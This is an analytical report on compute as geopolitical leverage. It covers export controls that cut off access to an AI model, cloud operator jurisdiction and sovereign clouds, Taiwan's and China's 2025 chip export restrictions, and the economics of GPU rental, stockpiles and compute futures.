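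A customer renting GPUs in Stockholm to run its own model lost nothing in June, but the Swedish location did not protect customers that depended on Fable 5. Data residency determines where the provider stores a customer's data and does not guarantee that a particular service will continue.

Many Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as a suspension of access for non-US users. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objects that American users lost access too, and that the government probably targeted foreigners only because export control was the quickest tool it had. The association is probably right about the motive, but this would have been little comfort to allies, because once officials could choose among customers, they let American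 organizations back in first.

### Why the operator's nationality matters

The Israeli unit's data was in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government had no part in the decision to cut the unit off. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a country can most easily impose its rules on data centers within its own borders, because enforcing laws abroad is difficult and other governments may resist. This is true of inspections and seizures, but to disconnect a customer, the government only has to order the company's headquarters to do it, and the company's engineers can carry out the order over the network.

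The host government could send police to the building, but the servers would be of little immediate use without the operator's software and staff, and the identity system may run in another country. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run the system. A country that hosts an American company's data center has a good deal of legal sovereignty over it but much less operational sovereignty.

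Richardson and colleagues use their review of data centers outside the United States to estimate how much of the world's compute Washington could claim authority over. They start from another research group's figure that 54% of data center capacity is on American soil. They then add the part of the remaining 46% that American companies operate, which is 48% by investment value:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

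For data centers meant for AI, the same calculation gives about 80%.

These figures are rough. They treat a dollar of investment as a fixed amount of compute, and they include data centers not yet built. They also count projects with no identifiable operator as not American. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the value. If that also held for the unidentified projects, the worldwide total would be nearly 90%. The American share could also be overstated, since the review probably misses many data centers in China, few of which are likely to have American operators.

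China has much less of this kind of influence. In the review, eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, had Chinese operators but no American ones, while 26 had American operators but no Chinese ones.

A cloud company can also be subject to more than one government's laws. Microsoft is American, but the sanctions it applied to Russian companies and Nayara were European. A customer choosing a cloud company therefore has to consider where the company's subsidiaries are incorporated as well as where it is headquartered. American sanctions generally bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. The parent company and its American staff are still forbidden to help a subsidiary do what they may not do themselves.

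### Contracts and promises to go to court

Cloud contracts give customers little protection against a government order. They usually let the provider suspend service when the law requires it, and limit compensation for an outage to a credit on the bill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and had no contractual remedy. Companies' plans for supplier failures did not cover this risk, because the supplier had not failed and could not restore the service.

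Contracts are more useful when the provider itself decides to end the service. They can require notice and a period for retrieving data, and a customer with a good contract has a stronger case in court. Nayara got its accounts back two days after suing, though it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to go to court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to store backup copies of its software code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court.

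Microsoft has fought such cases before, but new legislation can undo a provider's victory in court. From 2013 it resisted an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and in 2016 it won on appeal. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress changed the law to require American companies to hand over data wherever they kept it.

Timing is a more immediate problem because an order usually stays in force while the provider contests it, unless a judge suspends it. American courts have little power to review export-control decisions and tend to defer to the government on national security. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but complied that evening. The government lifted the controls before the customer's lawsuit produced a published ruling.

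Microsoft's promise is also narrowly worded. It covers an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but might not cover sanctions on one person or institution, as in Khan's case. It would not have helped Nayara, an Indian company that Microsoft cut off to comply with European law. Still, the promise probably makes a broad American order against Europe less likely, because Washington would expect a public court battle with one of America's largest companies.

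### Sovereign clouds

European governments and companies have looked to "sovereign" clouds for stronger protection. The term covers arrangements that differ widely, most importantly in who owns the operator and who writes its software.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. The cloud is separate from Amazon's others and is run by German companies with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says it could keep operating without a connection to the rest of the world, and that its European staff would have a copy of the source code. These arrangements make it harder for someone in the United States to switch the cloud off, but Amazon still owns it. If the US government ordered Amazon to cut off a European customer, Amazon's instructions to the cloud's German managers might conflict with German law, and it is still untested which would prevail.

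Some French clouds have European owners but run American software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's products, and the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. France's strictest security standard for clouds, SecNumCloud, limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% and all of them together to 39%. The US government has no direct authority to make Thales close a customer's account, but it could forbid Google from supplying updates. The cloud would keep running at first, then become steadily less secure as people found flaws that S3NS could not easily fix.

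A European company that writes its own software or uses open-source products avoids this problem, but it still needs American-designed chips and remains subject to European law. A European sovereign cloud would have protected Khan from American sanctions, but not Nayara or the Russian companies, which lost their services because of European sanctions.

Switching to any of these clouds would not have preserved access to Fable 5, because the restriction applied to the model wherever it ran. The best protection against losing a model is to keep a copy of an open-weight one, because governments cannot readily recall a downloaded copy. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them and run them on their own computers.

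Open-weight models were less capable at the cyberdefense tasks for which governments most wanted Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test in July 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Most of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, and if Beijing restricted future versions, as it could, downloaded copies would keep working but fall behind.

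### Locally owned data centers

A country or company is best protected from being cut off if it owns its GPUs and employs the people who run them, as China's defense university did with the Intel processors in Tianhe-2.

Few countries have much of this kind of capacity. In Richardson and colleagues' review, domestic companies were identified as the operators of only 11% of the investment, and 19% of the investment in AI projects. Building more is slow and uncertain. The researchers found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, in 12% of all projects. The figure was about 25% in France and the Netherlands, partly because of environmental rules in the Dutch case.

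Local ownership also does not remove dependence on American suppliers. Every AI project in the review that had public information about its GPUs used American-designed ones. American companies operated, supplied or invested in projects worth 93% of the AI investment. A local owner can keep operating after a cutoff for as long as its chips remain useful, but an AI developer that needs the newest chips would feel the effects within a few years.

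After the June directive, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Pooling would spread the cost, and if several countries hosted the capacity, no single government could cut off all of it. But each member would still depend on its partners for the capacity outside its borders, and all of them would still have to buy American chips.

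For most customers, a tested backup with a provider under a different government is cheaper than any of this. Nayara switched to Rediff, Khan to Proton Mail, and the Israeli unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon. Other companies could readily supply the services they needed. A developer that lost several thousand GPUs in late 2026 would find them much harder to replace, because AWS had already sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027. It could rely on a backup only if it had reserved the GPUs in advance, and it would have to pay for them while they sat idle.

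## Taiwan's chip restrictions on South Africa and China's on Nexperia

In most of the cases so far, the United States, the European Union or an American company withheld the supply. In autumn 2025, Taiwan and China each restricted chip exports in a dispute. Taiwan announced restrictions on South Africa and suspended them two days later, before they had stopped any shipments. China barred the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from exporting from its Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers in North America, Europe and Japan were short of parts. Neither dispute concerned AI chips, but they help to show when a chip restriction works and whether Taiwan could decide on its own to withhold AI chips.

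### The office in Pretoria

South Africa broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in the late 1990s. A 1997 agreement let Taiwan keep an unofficial embassy, the Taipei Liaison Office, in Pretoria, where the South African government sits. In April 2024 South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, asked Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, the commercial capital, within six months. DIRCO justified the move in *International Relations and Cooperation on Taipei Liaison Office relocation*, saying that a trade office in Johannesburg would reflect the "non-political and non-diplomatic nature" of the relationship. Taiwan blamed pressure from Beijing and left the office where it was. In July 2025 South Africa announced that it had downgraded and renamed the office.

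On September 23, 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry said that exporters would need its approval to ship 47 products to South Africa. The list included integrated circuits, memory, and diode and transistor chips, according to *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (Tseng and Thompson, 2025). Taiwan had never before acted on its own to impose chip controls on a country. The rule would have taken effect in late November, after a required two months of public notice, but the ministry put it on hold on September 25, before the notice period had formally begun (Taipei Times, 2025).

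South Africa had little to lose, because it bought only about $4 million of the listed goods from Taiwan in 2024, or about 0.001% of its GDP. Its car factories use many more chips than that, but they belong to global companies that mostly buy chips centrally. A Taiwanese official quoted in another Taipei Times (2025) article acknowledged this, which suggests that Taiwan was not trying to do as much damage as it could.

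South Africa also had ways to respond. *Taiwan starts weaponizing chip access* reports that South Africa's foreign ministry pointed to the country's exports of palladium, a metal used in chipmaking, and that China offered to supply more chips. The palladium threat was weak, since Russia mines about as much and most of the metal goes into catalytic converters. But South Africa could easily buy ordinary diodes and memory chips from China, so the restriction would probably have been an inconvenience at worst.

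### Why Taiwan drew back

Taiwan's official explanation for walking back the restrictions is that South Africa had asked for talks. Reem VP (2025), in an opinion article, called that request a win in itself. Daily Investor's *Taiwan walks back restrictions on South Africa*, a Bloomberg report, suggests that officials had second thoughts, possibly about the effect on TSMC. African Business' *Taiwan U-turns on chip export controls to South Africa* (2025) mentions reports that the government feared a backlash.

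The two explanations are compatible, but Taiwan's haste supports the second. The restriction would not have affected South Africa until late November, so Taiwan could have kept some pressure on Pretoria by letting the notice period run during talks. Instead, it gave up that pressure in exchange for a promise to negotiate.

The promised talks had not taken place by January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *South African lawmaker questions decision to relocate Taiwan office* (2026). In July Taiwan protested again, this time because South Africa's online travel system listed it as "Taiwan, China". On November 17, 2026, Taiwan said it had recently sent South Africa proposals on how to hold the talks, SETN's *南非降格台灣駐處逼遷館！外交部曝最新進展* reports. So after almost 14 months, the two governments had still not agreed on a format.

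South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, has told parliament that moving Taiwan's office is not negotiable, but the office remains in Pretoria with its old sign and tax exemptions. According to Sputnik's *南非要求“台灣代表處”遷址三年未果，雙方陷僵局* (2026), Lamola explained that Taiwan owns the building and that the constitution's protection of property limits the government's power to force it out. This protection has probably helped Taiwan more in the dispute than its chip restrictions have.

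Taiwan's chip-related exports to South Africa fell by 58% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to SETN's *晶片反擊暗中發酵*. The restrictions never came into force, though the headline implies they had a hidden effect. The trade is so small that a few cancelled orders could explain the drop, and some South African buyers may also have switched suppliers as a precaution.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that chip controls were among the measures Taiwan was assessing, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

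### China's export ban on Nexperia

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that switch and regulate current in cars and appliances. It sells roughly 110 billion of them a year for about $2 billion, or around two cents each. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law, to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. Just Auto reports that the government feared Wingtech would move European production to China. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

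US actions were part of the background to the Dutch order. Wingtech was on the Entity List, and the day before the order, BIS extended the list to subsidiaries such as Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own concerns.

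China's commerce ministry responded on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. The ban also stopped many chips made in Europe, because Nexperia prints circuits on silicon wafers there, then ships the wafers to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and package them. Transport Topics' *China to Resume Nexperia Chip Exports, Dutch Leader Says* puts the Chinese plant's share of Nexperia's volume before the crisis at about half, while *China lifts Nexperia export ban*, in the newsletter asiabits, puts it at 70%.

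Carmakers warned that their stocks would last only weeks, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. Honda halted its factory in Celaya, Mexico, in late October, less than four weeks after the ban. Nissan also reduced production, and the German parts maker Bosch cut working hours, according to Particle News' *China eases Nexperia export curbs after Busan talks*. Honda had by far the largest published loss, although the missing parts sell for a few cents each. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its production by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) that financial year, or about $9,000 for each vehicle not built.

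### A settlement that left the company divided

The main step toward a settlement was the October 30 truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, which also suspended the American subsidiary rule. The White House then announced that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Nexperia U-Turn*. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof confirmed on November 7 that China would allow deliveries, and Beijing soon exempted chips for civilian use. The Netherlands suspended its order on November 19, calling China's decision a "show of goodwill", as Inayatullah (2025) reports in *Netherlands to give up control of Nexperia in China dispute*.

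Supply remained disrupted after the ban was lifted because Nexperia's European and Chinese halves had stopped cooperating. The headquarters had suspended wafer shipments to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit refused to pay for them and ignored instructions. It also said it could not guarantee the quality of chips the plant had delivered since mid-October, according to European Interest's *Power struggle over chipmaker Nexperia a threat to global auto production*. The Chinese unit announced that it would operate independently, according to Feng and Perez's *A timeline of the Sino-Dutch row over the control of chipmaker Nexperia*. Honda had to stop factories in Japan and China for several days around the New Year, more than six weeks after the Dutch had backed down.

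China got the Dutch government to suspend its order, but the settlement did not return Nexperia to its Chinese owner, Wingtech. Schoof said Zhang's suspension had not been part of the negotiations, according to Bits&Chips' *China to resume Nexperia chip exports as conflict cools*. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and left the suspension in place. Nexperia has since chosen an Indian company, Tata Electronics, to manufacture some of its chips. This should make it less dependent on its Chinese plant in Dongguan, which may lose business for good.

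### Why one restriction hurt and the other did not

The value of the trade is a poor measure of how much the target depends on it. DW cites a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Nexperia supplies 49% of the electronic components in the European car industry. Nexperia's sales are only $2 billion, so this can hardly mean 49% by value, and it probably refers to the simple parts in which Nexperia specializes. A car contains hundreds of these parts, and a carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks a two-cent transistor in its brake controls.

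Other companies make similar transistors, so the carmakers' main problem was time. They have to test a replacement part and approve it for each system that uses it, which can take months, while their stocks lasted only weeks. The gap between the two largely determined how much production they lost. A carmaker with six months of parts in storage, at a trivial cost per vehicle, could probably have ignored the ban. South Africa would have had two months' notice to stock up on chips that were easy to find elsewhere.

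Most of the companies that the Chinese ban hurt were neither Dutch nor party to the dispute. This probably made the ban more effective, since the Netherlands has a small car industry and might have held out longer if alarmed German carmakers and the European Commission had not been looking for a way out. But the harm also gave carmakers around the world a reason to approve a second supplier outside China, so the same ban would probably do less damage in a few years.

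Both governments also risked harming their own interests. The Dongguan plant needed European wafers, and its headquarters could stop sending them. This limited how long China could keep the ban without idling a factory on its own territory, though Chinese wafer makers could gradually replace some of the supply. Taiwan risked very little trade with South Africa, but it could have lost the confidence of TSMC's customers elsewhere. They accept having most of their chips made on one island partly because they expect its government not to interfere, and a restriction over the location of an office could have made them fear restrictions over other disputes.

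China's export ban clearly made the dispute urgent, and the Dutch suspended their order only after deliveries resumed. But the settlement was part of the larger truce between Washington and Beijing, so it is harder to say how much of the Dutch retreat the ban caused. If China had faced the Netherlands alone, without an American president who wanted a deal, the ban might have taken longer to work.

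### Whether Taiwan could withhold AI chips by its own decision

The political scientist Sung Wen-ti, quoted in the *Taipei Times*, described the South African restriction as an attempt to build "an autonomous deterrent". AI chips would be much better suited to deterrence than diodes and memory, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and no other company could replace it for years.

Taiwan has the legal power to restrict chip exports, and has required licences for sensitive exports since 1994 under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). It also keeps its own list of restricted foreign companies, and added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. EY's *安永稅務焦點* (2026) notes that the government updates its lists frequently and keeps a separate list for high-tech goods going to Russia and Belarus.

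An AI chip made in Taiwan with American technology may need export permission from both Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan can block a sale that the United States allows, but it cannot override an American ban. Taiwan's controls add little to the restrictions on China while American controls are strict, but they would matter more if the United States relaxed its own.

The H200 came close to being such a case once BIS was willing to license it for China, since Taiwan could in principle have refused to export it. But each H200 has to pass through an American laboratory first, so Taiwan ships it to the United States. To stop it, Taiwan would have had to block a delivery to its main military supporter because of where the chips might go next.

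Nvidia's ownership of the chips creates the same difficulty with other countries. Taiwan controls goods as they leave its territory, while Nvidia and the server makers decide who eventually gets them. To put real pressure on South Africa in 2025, Taiwan could have tried to block the 3,000 Nvidia GPUs that Cassava Technologies, an African data center company, was planning to install there. At about $30,000 each, they would have cost $90 million, more than twenty times the annual trade that Taiwan threatened to restrict. Taiwan could have refused to license direct shipments, but servers often go through factories in other countries first. It would therefore have needed Nvidia to promise that none of the chips would end up in South Africa, and it has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule for punishing a breach abroad. Cassava's customers could also have rented GPUs in another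 country.

Taiwan could avoid this problem by stopping all AI chip exports, or by threatening to. No customer could get around that, and the effect on American companies would be severe. But Taiwan would lose the income and probably American protection too. TSMC also depends on American factory equipment and software, which Washington could withhold in response. The threat would be believable only in an extreme crisis, such as an attack on the island, when exports might stop anyway.

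Taiwan has more practical control over where TSMC builds its most advanced factories. It requires TSMC's foreign plants to use older manufacturing processes than the newest ones in Taiwan, and in October 2025 it rejected an American proposal to make half of the chips the United States needs on American soil. This slows the loss of the position in chipmaking that Taiwan would need to choose who gets a particular GPU, although it does not give Taiwan that choice. By that October, TSMC had begun making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but it still had to package them in Taiwan.

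## How rented compute differs from oil and rare earths

Countries that import oil or rare earths keep reserves in case their supply is cut off, and larger stocks of parts would have protected carmakers in the same way when China banned Nexperia's exports. A company that rents GPUs cannot build a reserve, because it is buying computing time, which cannot be stored. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after its supplier stops selling, but it falls behind rivals that can still buy new ones.

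A cut in compute differs from the 1973 oil embargo and China's 2010 restrictions on rare earths in ways that affect who suffers and how soon. Those are the usual precedents, and investors and policy researchers often call compute the new oil.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. By November they had also cut their total output by about a quarter. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

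A cloud company can single out a customer much more easily than an oil exporter can, because it knows whose account is using each GPU. Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another. When Arab producers embargoed the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, the international oil companies sent those countries non-Arab oil and sent Arab oil to other customers, so the embargo did little by itself. The producers' cut in total output caused most of the damage, and it also hurt countries they had no quarrel with.

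The oil producers lost little by withholding oil, because they could later sell what they had left in the ground at the higher price. Saudi Arabia earned roughly five times as much from oil in 1974 as in 1973.

The importers responded by building stocks. In November 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports. The United States keeps crude oil in underground salt caverns, where it lasts for decades. Governments are still adding reserves. Hoisch and Franke (2026), in *German cabinet approves gas reserve draft law*, report that Germany's cabinet approved a plan in November to store 24 terawatt-hours of natural gas, about ten days of average German consumption.

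### China's rare earths and Japan in 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, though Chinese officials denied an embargo. China produced about 97% of the world's supply at the time, according to *On Sovereign Compute*, an essay by Ornn, a company that publishes GPU rental prices. Japan released the captain on September 24.

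How much China withheld is still disputed. Ornn links a tenfold rise in some prices to the restrictions that followed the quarrel. But in July, two months before the collision, Beijing had cut its worldwide export quotas for the year by about 40%. Some later studies of Japanese customs data also found no clear collapse in deliveries. The quota cut probably explains more of the price rise than the quarrel does.

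Japanese manufacturers had stocks to draw on while they looked for alternatives. The government subsidized recycling and products that needed less of the metals, and helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. Prices had fallen most of the way back by 2013.

### Why nobody can store a GPU-hour

Rented compute resembles electricity more than oil or metal. A power station or GPU that stands idle for an hour never recovers that hour's output. A customer that rents 10,000 GPUs for November and uses only half of them cannot carry the unused capacity into December.

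The seller can't save the time either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, gives $6.53 an hour as the going rate for an H200 in late November 2026. At a slightly higher rent of $7.19, 10,000 idle GPUs would cost their owner about $1.7 million a day:

10,000 × 24 × $7.19 = $1,725,600

Turning off a GPU saves its owner very little. Each GPU in an eight-GPU server accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the saving is about 10 cents an hour, not counting cooling.

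A cloud company that disconnects a customer therefore has to find another one or lose the income for good. Suppose it takes a month to rent out those 10,000 GPUs again, and the new customer pays 10% less. The company loses about $52 million in the first month and about $5 million in each month after that. During a shortage, it might find a new customer within days, at the same rent or a higher one. So withholding rented compute costs the company least when the customer would find it hardest to replace.

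Nobody can store GPU-hours, but a developer can keep what it makes with them, much as a smelter can keep the aluminium it makes with electricity. If a developer expects its access to be cut, it can use all its rented GPUs for one training run and download the finished model. After the cut, it would still need compute to run the model for its users, and its research would slow or stop.

### Stockpiled chips and national reserves

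Chips are easier to store than computing time, and Huawei stockpiled them before its supply from TSMC ended in 2020. But stored chips do no computing and become outdated. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, a chip that spends two years in a warehouse has about half the performance of a new one, while a barrel of oil still holds the same energy. Storing chips makes sense for a buyer that expects its supply to be cut off and has no room to install them yet. Otherwise, the buyer does better to run them at once.

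This makes a national compute reserve hard to design. Ornn describes governments as stockpiling capacity through national GPU reserves, citing India's pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, a $2 billion Canadian program and ¥10 trillion of planned Japanese investment through 2030. But these programs mostly pay for computing that people will use right away, as when India subsidizes rentals from private companies. Even if all 38,000 of India's GPUs were H100s, they would be about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

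A reserve of 10,000 idle GPUs would forgo about $630 million a year in rent at the rate above, and the government would have to replace the GPUs every few years. It would be cheaper for the government to keep the right to take over GPUs that are already running. In a crisis, it could move them from advertising or entertainment to hospitals and defense. The GPUs would have to be in the country, with local staff able to run them without the foreign supplier.

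### A sudden cut, worked through

Suppose suppliers cut off a country with a 90-day oil reserve, an AI developer that rents compute with 90 days' notice of termination, and a developer that owns its GPUs. On day 90, the country runs out of oil and the renter loses its compute, but the owner still has its GPUs.

A country that loses its oil imports can make its reserve last longer by using less oil. If it imported half its oil and its reserve could replace those imports for 90 days, cutting consumption by 10% would reduce the daily draw on the reserve by 20%, so the reserve would last about 112 days. A renter with 90 days' notice before losing access to GPUs cannot extend that period by using fewer of them at the start. The renter also depends on the supplier to honour the notice period, which a government order can override, whereas the country already has the oil in its own tanks.

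The owner doesn't run out, but it loses some chips to faults each year and cannot replace them, while its rivals keep growing. If the owner and a rival start with equal amounts of compute, the owner's compute as a share of the rival's after t years is:

((1 − r) / g)^t

Here r is the share of its chips that the owner loses each year, and g is the factor by which the rival's compute grows each year. If the owner loses 5% of its chips a year and the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold, then after two years:

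(0.95 / 2.5)² = 0.38² ≈ 0.14

The owner has 14% as much compute as its rival. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the owner would fall to 8% of its rival's compute.

| Time since the cut | Country with 90 days of oil | Renter with 90 days' notice | Owner's remaining chips | Owner's share of rival's compute if it grows 2.5-fold a year | Same, at 3.3-fold |
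|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Normal supply | Normal supply | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Day 91 | None, without rationing | None | 99% | 79% | 74% |
| 1 year | None | None | 95% | 38% | 29% |
| 2 years | None | None | 90% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 years | None | None | 86% | 5% | 2% |

(The table assumes a complete cut with no new supplier. In practice a country would usually keep some domestic oil or other imports, and a renter might find another cloud company.)

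The lower growth rate may be the better guide to the next two years. In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If the average 2025 chip had the computing power of 1.2 H100s and each year's chips are 44% more powerful than the previous year's, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about sixfold over 2026 and 2027, or close to 2.5-fold a year. A leading developer's computing power could still grow faster than the world's.

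The failure rate, r, matters much less. Raising it from 5% to 9% lowers the two-year result only from 14% to 13%. The higher figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, when faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted the work at a rate equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs each year, although technicians could repair or restart some of the faulty GPUs.

An owner that is not trying to keep up with the leaders is also harmed less than a share of 14% suggests, because it still has 90% of its chips and better software lets it do more with them. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, two years after the cut the owner's remaining chips could train a model that would have needed about seven times its original compute on the day of the cut. Its relative position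 would be no better, since its rivals would have the same software, but a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices could manage with these chips for years.

### How customers rent GPUs

A renter's exposure to a cut depends heavily on its contract.

| Terms | Commitment | What can go wrong for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | By the hour | The supplier has no GPUs left the next time the customer asks |
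| Interruptible | By the hour, at a discount | The supplier takes the GPUs back at short notice |
| Reserved | A fixed number of GPUs for months or years, which the customer pays for whether or not it uses them | The supplier does not renew |
| Multi-year cluster contract | A whole cluster, sometimes before anyone has built it | The data center opens late, or a new rule bars the customer |

Even very large customers do not always have long commitments. Parekh writes that SpaceX, which owns big AI data centers in and around Memphis, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore withhold a great deal of compute within three months, but its customers could also leave, and it would lose billions of dollars a month in income.

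Most large compute deals are private and made to order. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an AI company executive calling Amazon or CoreWeave, a large neocloud, to ask for a price. Buyers find it hard to compare offers because GPU-hours are not interchangeable. A B200 does more work in an hour than an H100. A thousand GPUs for an hour are useless for a job that needs one GPU for a thousand hours without a break. Ten thousand GPUs in one building, with fast links between them, can train a model that the same number scattered over fifty sites could not. Customers also care which country the building is in, how reliable the service is and whose law applies.

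Oil also varies, so traders use reference grades such as Brent and West Texas Intermediate. For compute, the auction company Auctionomics, co-founded by the economist Paul Milgrom, and the exchange builder OneChronos have proposed combinatorial auctions, in which a buyer can bid for several alternatives at once. The buyer might offer one price for B200s and a slightly lower total for more hours on H100s, with another discount if the seller may interrupt the work. The auction then searches for the set of bids that makes the best use of the available chips. Salmon expected the market to open soon after September 2025.

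If such a market handled most rentals and buyers could resell their time, suppliers would find it harder to deny compute to one customer. Someone else could buy the hours and pass them on, as the oil companies did with oil in 1973. But the operator would still have to give the final user access to its machines, so it could check who that user was.

### Price indices and delayed futures

Several companies publish reference prices for GPU-hours. Silicon Data collects rates from cloud companies, data centers and private rentals, and Ornn tracks completed rental deals. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that S&P Global's Platts, which also assesses oil prices, began publishing daily US prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on December 1, 2026. Platts publishes 16 prices, covering on-demand and interruptible service for each chip in dollars per GPU-hour and per million tokens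 of output (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). The Platts prices do not cover the long private contracts under which the biggest developers get much of their compute.

Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026) reported that CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, planned to list contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 prices on October 5. Each contract covers one month's rent for one GPU, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026).

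A developer could use these contracts to protect itself against a price rise. If it buys 1,000 of them at $6 an hour and the index then averages $9 for the month, it gains $3 an hour on each contract. Over 730 hours that comes to about $2.2 million in total, which covers the extra rent on 1,000 GPUs. Because the contracts pay money rather than computing time, they would help a customer that one cloud company had refused and another would accept, but would do little for a Chinese developer that no supplier is allowed to serve.

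The futures still needed approval from the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). On August 19 the CFTC asked for public comment, which Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026) describes as an early step. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. CME missed its October date for lack of approval, as Campbell had predicted in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

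Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator had more than 100 responses by late October. In mid-November two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that the startup Compute Desk had just raised $45 million, partly to develop technology for physical delivery. A contract with physical delivery would give the buyer actual GPU time. It would be more useful in a shortage, but export rules would apply as they do to any other rental.

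### Rents in 2026

Rents rose steeply during the shortage of 2026. In late November, renting a B200 still cost 48% more than in late August, according to figures in Parekh. Over the same period, the price of Anthropic's tokens fell by 49%. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers were therefore paying more for compute and earning less from each token. Customers used more AI as it got cheaper, but growth in their spending slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users.

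Rents had begun to fall by then. On Ornn's index, the rent for a B300 fell 24% from mid-October, while the H200's fell 16% and the B200's about 9% from early November. In the last week of November, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent it charged for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. After the cut, small customers paid about as much as Anthropic and Google.

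Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was already offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. It preferred a discount to the risk of an idle cluster, as one would expect of a seller that cannot store unused computing time to sell later.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said on November 28 that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rental price was rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has an interest in high rents, but his statement is compatible with SemiAnalysis's report, which covered small clusters.

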